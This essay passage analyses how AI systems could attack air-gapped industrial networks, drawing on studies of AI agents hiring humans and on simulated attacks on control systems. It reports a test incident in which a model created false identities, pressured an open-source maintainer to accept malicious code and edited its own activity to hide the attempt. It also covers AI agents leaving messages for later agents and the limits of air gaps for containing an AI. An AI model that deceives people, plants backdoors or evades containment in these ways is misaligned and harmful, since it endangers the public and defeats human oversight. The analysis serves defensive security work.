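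An air gap therefore keeps out most criminals and anyone who needs quick results. Spy services, insiders, compromised suppliers and old worms that nobody controls can still get through. The worms are the easiest to stop, by scanning removable media and inserting it less often, yet they caused the infection at Itami and perhaps the one at US Central Command.

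## What an AI attacker with time and human helpers would change

An AI system attacking from outside has the same five tasks as any other intruder: getting in, getting code to run, spreading to the right machine, receiving instructions and getting results out. No publicly known attack by an AI system has crossed an air gap. The evidence comes from tests on simulated networks, attacks on connected ones, and a few cases in which AI systems tried to hire or deceive real people. So far, AI has greatly reduced the human effort needed for the parts of an attack done at a computer, but someone still has to physically enter the site.

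### Studying contractors

Stuxnet's makers had to learn which firms supplied Iran's nuclear programme before they could infect five of them. Such research involves reading many documents, most of them useless, and connecting a few details. An AI system can do this for many sites at once, in any language, for far less than a team of analysts would cost.

*AI in the Breach*, a report by the industrial security company Dragos, describes an intruder who used Anthropic's model Claude against a Mexican water utility. Claude had no background information on the utility's industrial systems, but it recognised one server as a probable gateway to them. It then studied the manufacturer's documentation and tried many likely passwords. None worked, and Dragos saw no sign that the intruder had reached the equipment that runs the water supply.

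The intruder apparently didn't need to be a specialist to find the most valuable target. But Claude could test passwords only because the server was reachable over a network. Against an isolated plant, the same research would lead the attacker to a contractor's office computer, and they would then have to wait for the contractor to visit the plant.

### Hiring strangers

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) pay people to run errands. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 jobs publicly listed on 20 February. Software had posted 99 (33%) through the site's automated channels, although a person may have been directing it. The median pay was $25. The site labelled nearly every employer as human, so workers could not tell whether they were dealing with a person.

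Most of the jobs could be done from anywhere, but twelve involved gathering or checking information, such as taking photographs that recorded their location, or phoning an organisation and reporting the answers. One agent asked for a worker to hand a man a cold Pepsi at the door of a private club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. This is the closest published example to carrying a device into a guarded site, although the worker didn't have to go inside.

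The service also seems to have worked badly at first. Mehta and Deshkumar found that employers had filled hardly any of the places on offer. A reporter worked for two days and earned nothing, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). The service has since grown to more than 11,000 job ads, and an agent helping to run a convention paid someone to deliver beer, according to Semafor's *ai agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks*. The company says on the website of its investor Y Combinator that it is also using the service in an AI-managed laundromat.

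Hired strangers could photograph a gate or leave USB drives in a car park, so a foreign intruder would not have to travel there. They could not get past the guards. The AI would have to hire someone who already had a pass, and such a person is unlikely to be registered on RentAHuman. The company reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of launching, roughly one in 11,000 of the world's adults. If they were a random sample of those adults, a plant with 500 employees would have about a one in twenty chance of employing any of them.

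*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) points out that an AI agent could divide a crime into errands and hire people who don't know what they are part of. Under the law the paper describes, a worker's guilt would probably depend on what they knew. Keeping workers ignorant also helps the intruder, because a worker who doesn't suspect a crime won't report one. But this works much better for a delivery to a doorstep than for one to a computer behind a checkpoint, where the worker can tell from the rules that something is wrong.

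Simple screening could stop some of this. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven rules, mostly based on keywords, that flagged 52 of the jobs, only one of them wrongly. The site was not using such rules at the time. A careful employer could evade the rules by rewording the advertisement.

### Deceiving and persuading

The clearest case of an AI system trying to manipulate real people happened by accident. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, was measuring how well seven models could attack simulated networks. It had given them internet access and switched off the safeguards against misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the company's Claude Mythos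 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

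Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. However, AISI had set up some runs wrongly, so the model believed it could not solve the task within the rules, and it was unclear how far it thought the people were fictional. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Neither an intruder nor a defender can therefore be sure that a model will refuse to manipulate helpers.

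The maintainer's case is very different from getting a device into a guarded site. He refused even though he could have approved the code from his desk as part of his normal work. An employee who carries in a stranger's device has to knowingly break a rule, in a place with guards, and may lose their job or go to prison.

An intruder can avoid such an alarming request by tricking a contractor into opening a file on an ordinary office computer. If the malware then gets onto a drive or laptop that the contractor takes to the site anyway, nobody has to agree to carry it. Mythos 5 attempted the first part of this by sending files and messages to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. According to AISI, a member of the public opened some malicious code, but suspected what it was and used a secure environment. A busier person might have been less careful, so this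 seems to be the route through people where AI is closest to success.

Persuading someone to help knowingly is harder. Krook describes the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot companion in December 2021 that he planned to kill the Queen. It encouraged him, and police later arrested him in the grounds of a royal residence, where he was carrying a crossbow. The judge found that the chatbot's words were part of the reason Chail acted. But Chail was mentally ill and already had the plan, so his case is weak evidence about whether an AI could persuade an honest engineer to betray an employer.

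AI has one clear advantage here in being able to keep up friendly conversations with hundreds of employees for months, though it couldn't meet them in person. Egor Kriuchkov spent days taking a single Tesla employee on outings before he mentioned malware. An experiment in which AI changes people's opinions would not settle whether such conversations could persuade employees to help an attacker, since people risk much less by agreeing with an argument than by committing a crime. Employers could find out more by testing their own staff, as many already do with fake phishing emails.

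### Ten sites at once

In the accept-or-report model, where each person approached has a 1% chance of accepting and a 10% chance of reporting, a recruiter succeeds at about 9% of sites. A human recruiter can work on only a few sites, but an AI could try ten at the same time. If they are independent, the chance that someone accepts at one or more of them is

1 − (1 − 0.09)^10 ≈ 61%

This figure matters only to an intruder who would accept any of the ten. A criminal group or a government that wants to disrupt a power station, no matter which one, might do so, but a spy who wants one country's war plans gains nothing from recruiting someone at the wrong ministry.

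The other nine attempts also aren't free. In this model every campaign ends in an acceptance or a report, so on average about nine of the ten sites would raise an alarm. What the defenders do with those alarms changes the result a great deal:

| Assumption | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Sites never warn each other | 61% |
| Sites never warn each other, and half of those who accept don't go through with it | 37% |
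| The AI tries one site at a time, and after the first report people elsewhere are ten times less likely to accept | 17% |
| The first report ends the whole operation | 9% |

The 17% figure holds only if a warning reaches the other sites before the AI does. If the AI approaches all ten sites in the same week and warnings take a month, the chance is close to 61% again. Defenders can share warnings quickly only if they are willing to admit that someone approached their staff, and companies and governments often prefer to keep such approaches secret.

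Being reported also does less harm to an AI attacker than to a human one. Kriuchkov was arrested because he had travelled to Nevada. An AI, or whoever runs it, may lose only a false identity and can return the next day with another. Mythos 5 considered switching identities in this way when its first attempt ran into trouble.

The AI can create new identities, but it has a limited number of employees to approach. Suppose only 50 people have access to an isolated network, and the AI approaches each of them once. Even if nobody acts on any report, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. By the time the AI has approached all 50, the site will have received about five reports. The AI could try the same people again, but those who refused will probably recognise the pattern.

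If the AI has already sent an employee a device and the employee reports the approach, the AI may lose its exploit as well as an identity. The employee can hand the device to investigators, who can then warn the maker of the software it exploits. Once the maker releases a fix, an expensive zero-day may become useless at all ten sites. An intruder who fears this might send only cheap malware at first, but that is easier to detect.

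### Finding flaws

AI has improved most at the second task, getting code to run. AISI measures this with exercises in finding and exploiting security weaknesses, and compares the models with human experts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed, on every attempt, all six exercises that take an expert more than eight hours. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of exercise a model could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. By May the exercises were too easy to measure the best models' abilities, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

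An intruder doesn't need those companies' permission. AISI also tested a leading open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without supervision, and found it four to seven months behind the best models. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

The most worrying flaws for isolated computers need no mistake by the user, like the Linux flaw behind usb2shell. If AI finds more of them, training staff not to open strange files will protect less than it does now. AI also helps software makers find and fix flaws, but owners of isolated networks often install the fixes months late. Faster discovery could therefore make connected computers safer while leaving isolated ones exposed to more known flaws.

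Easier access to software flaws would still not have changed every case. The first version of Stuxnet used no flaw in Windows, and Agent.btz needed only Autorun. Both attacks depended on a carrier, and an AI would have to wait for one too, even if it could write a perfect exploit in an afternoon.

### Reaching and controlling the machinery

AISI has also tested whether AI can carry out a whole attack. Cooling Tower, one of its two simulated networks, requires a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete this attack, in three of ten attempts. It also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in six of ten attempts.

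These results show that an AI system can get from an ordinary computer to industrial equipment without human help. But AISI gave the model access to the network, which is the hardest thing for an intruder to get when the network is isolated. Nobody was defending the networks, and the model could fail seven attempts out of ten without consequences. At a real plant, one failed attempt could stop a machine and bring an engineer to investigate.

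The model could also receive the result of each command immediately. If a USB drive carried commands and results across the gap once a week instead, an attack of 200 commands, each depending on the previous result, would take almost four years.

Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, built a tool called ALOHA around Claude and used it to recreate attacks on a more realistic target, a working model of a water treatment plant. According to PNNL (2026), recreating an attack of more than 100 steps took three hours, with a person guiding the tool and the tool correcting its own errors. Anthropic reported the laboratory's estimate that the work would otherwise have taken weeks.

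The result suggests that AI can greatly speed up writing attacks on unusual equipment. It also shows why Stuxnet's makers would still need a test plant. PNNL's researchers had the equipment, so they could run an attack, see what went wrong and try again. An AI system without it would have to rely on a simulation.

### Malware with its own model

If an AI outside an air-gapped network can't send instructions in, an intruder might put one inside. Some malware already uses language models while it runs, but it usually contacts them over the internet.

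*Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) describes several kinds of malware that send stolen documents to an outside model for analysis. An air gap cuts that link, so this malware would stop working on an isolated computer.

A second design uses a model that is already on the computer. *Living Off the LLM* (2025) showed that malware can use a model the owner had installed. In *Living off the Local Model*, Fleshman and Lucas (2026) used the small model that Google supplies with its Chrome browser to find and copy a secret key on a test laptop. The model succeeded in 60% of trials when given only a general goal, and in 82% (41 of 50) when given a numbered plan and a checklist. Chrome downloads this model from the internet, so most isolated computers won't have it. But owners who can't use online AI services may install a local model, which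 malware could then use.

In the third design, the malware carries the model with it. In *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models*, Hortea, Romano and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with air-gapped targets in mind. The models had between 20 million and 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model. The largest wrote working code for two short tasks nearly every time when given a detailed description of the method and up to five tries. The researchers concluded that such models still need too much computing power for widespread use in malware.

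The hardware inside the air gap limits the size of the model an attacker could run there. At four bits per parameter, a model with 1.5 billion parameters takes up 750 megabytes. An ordinary office computer can run that, though an old one may slow down noticeably, and a slow computer led to the discovery of the infected drives in Japan. A model with 500 billion parameters, closer in size to the best open ones, would take up 250 gigabytes, far more memory than an office computer has. A PLC could run neither, so the model would have to run on an engineer's computer.

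A built-in model could therefore replace some remote instructions, mainly simple ones. It could choose which documents to steal, which would save the attacker a round trip by USB drive. Fleshman and Lucas's model flagged 93% of the files that contained passwords or keys, although about a third of the files it flagged in the hardest test were false alarms. Good selection would help even more with a slow covert channel, which might have time to send only one page.

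Sabotage needs a different kind of judgement. Stuxnet could run without an operator because its makers had made every decision in advance, and a small model also does best with a plan supplied from outside. Five tries are acceptable when the malware can test its code safely, but it may get only one try on a running turbine.

### What stays difficult

Greater intelligence wouldn't remove some of the remaining obstacles. An AI can't enter a building, and a drive in an employee's desk drawer stays there until the employee needs it.

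Feedback is incomplete as well as slow. If a drive comes back with nothing on it, the malware may have failed to start, the employee may have used a different computer, or the guards may have found the malware and be waiting to see who collects the results. An AI can list these possibilities faster than a person, but it still needs more evidence to tell which one happened.

An AI attacker would make secret details of a plant harder to protect. Contractors keep drawings and project files on connected computers, and an AI could sort through thousands of stolen files to find the few that matter. It could not deduce a detail such as the label on a particular valve if nobody had written it down anywhere the AI could reach. Owners who rely on secrecy should therefore pay as much attention to their suppliers' computers as to their own.

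How much of an attack an intruder can test beforehand depends on the target. Nobody could buy a cascade of IR-1 centrifuges filled with uranium gas, but the PLCs in a water plant are commercial products. An attacker could buy the same model and practise on it, though not on the pumps and pipes it controls. Standard equipment is therefore the easier target for an AI, as Langner argued it was for people.

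### Does patience win?

On one reading of this evidence, a patient intruder will eventually cross an air gap. By the repeated-exposure formula, an intruder with a 5% chance of success each year has a 64% chance over 20 years, and many plants run longer than that. An AI doesn't retire or lose interest, and its successor will probably be more capable. An AI may also be able to pass on its work. During AISI's tests, one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

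On another reading, isolation forces an intruder to take slow, visible steps that involve people. An employee who is approached may report it, and each drive is evidence. Delay also gives the owner time to change the equipment. When Iran altered its cascades, Stuxnet's code for the old layout became useless. An AI working from outdated stolen drawings would have the same problem.

The 64% figure is based on a constant yearly chance. If owners learned from each attempt and halved that chance every five years, the total would never rise above about 40%. If AI doubled the yearly chance every five years instead, the total would reach about 99% after 20 years. The disagreement is about whether owners or attackers improve faster at the steps that limit the attack.

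At present those steps are the ones that depend on people, and there is little evidence of AI progress on them. Models have gone from failing to completing simulated industrial attacks, but the best-documented attempt by an AI to manipulate a stranger failed, and no AI is known to have got anyone to carry a device past a guard. This favours the second reading for a single well-run site. It is much less reassuring for a whole industry, where an intruder can pick a site that ignores reports and lets contractors plug in their own laptops. AISI also warned that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented success, and only narrowly.

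### An AI system kept behind an air gap

Owners can also use an air gap to contain an AI system. The system is already inside and running, so the first two of the intruder's tasks are done. The measures that help against a spy also help here: no hidden connections, no working radios, few people with access, and checks on every drive that leaves. An air gap also makes the model harder to steal, since sending 250 gigabytes at 1,000 bits per second would take about 63 years, although a single drive could hold it all. But an isolated AI is useful only if people read its answers and act on them, and every answer that someone takes outside crosses the gap. Isolation can limit how much gets out and how quickly, which gives people time to check, but it doesn't show whether the AI's advice is safe to follow.
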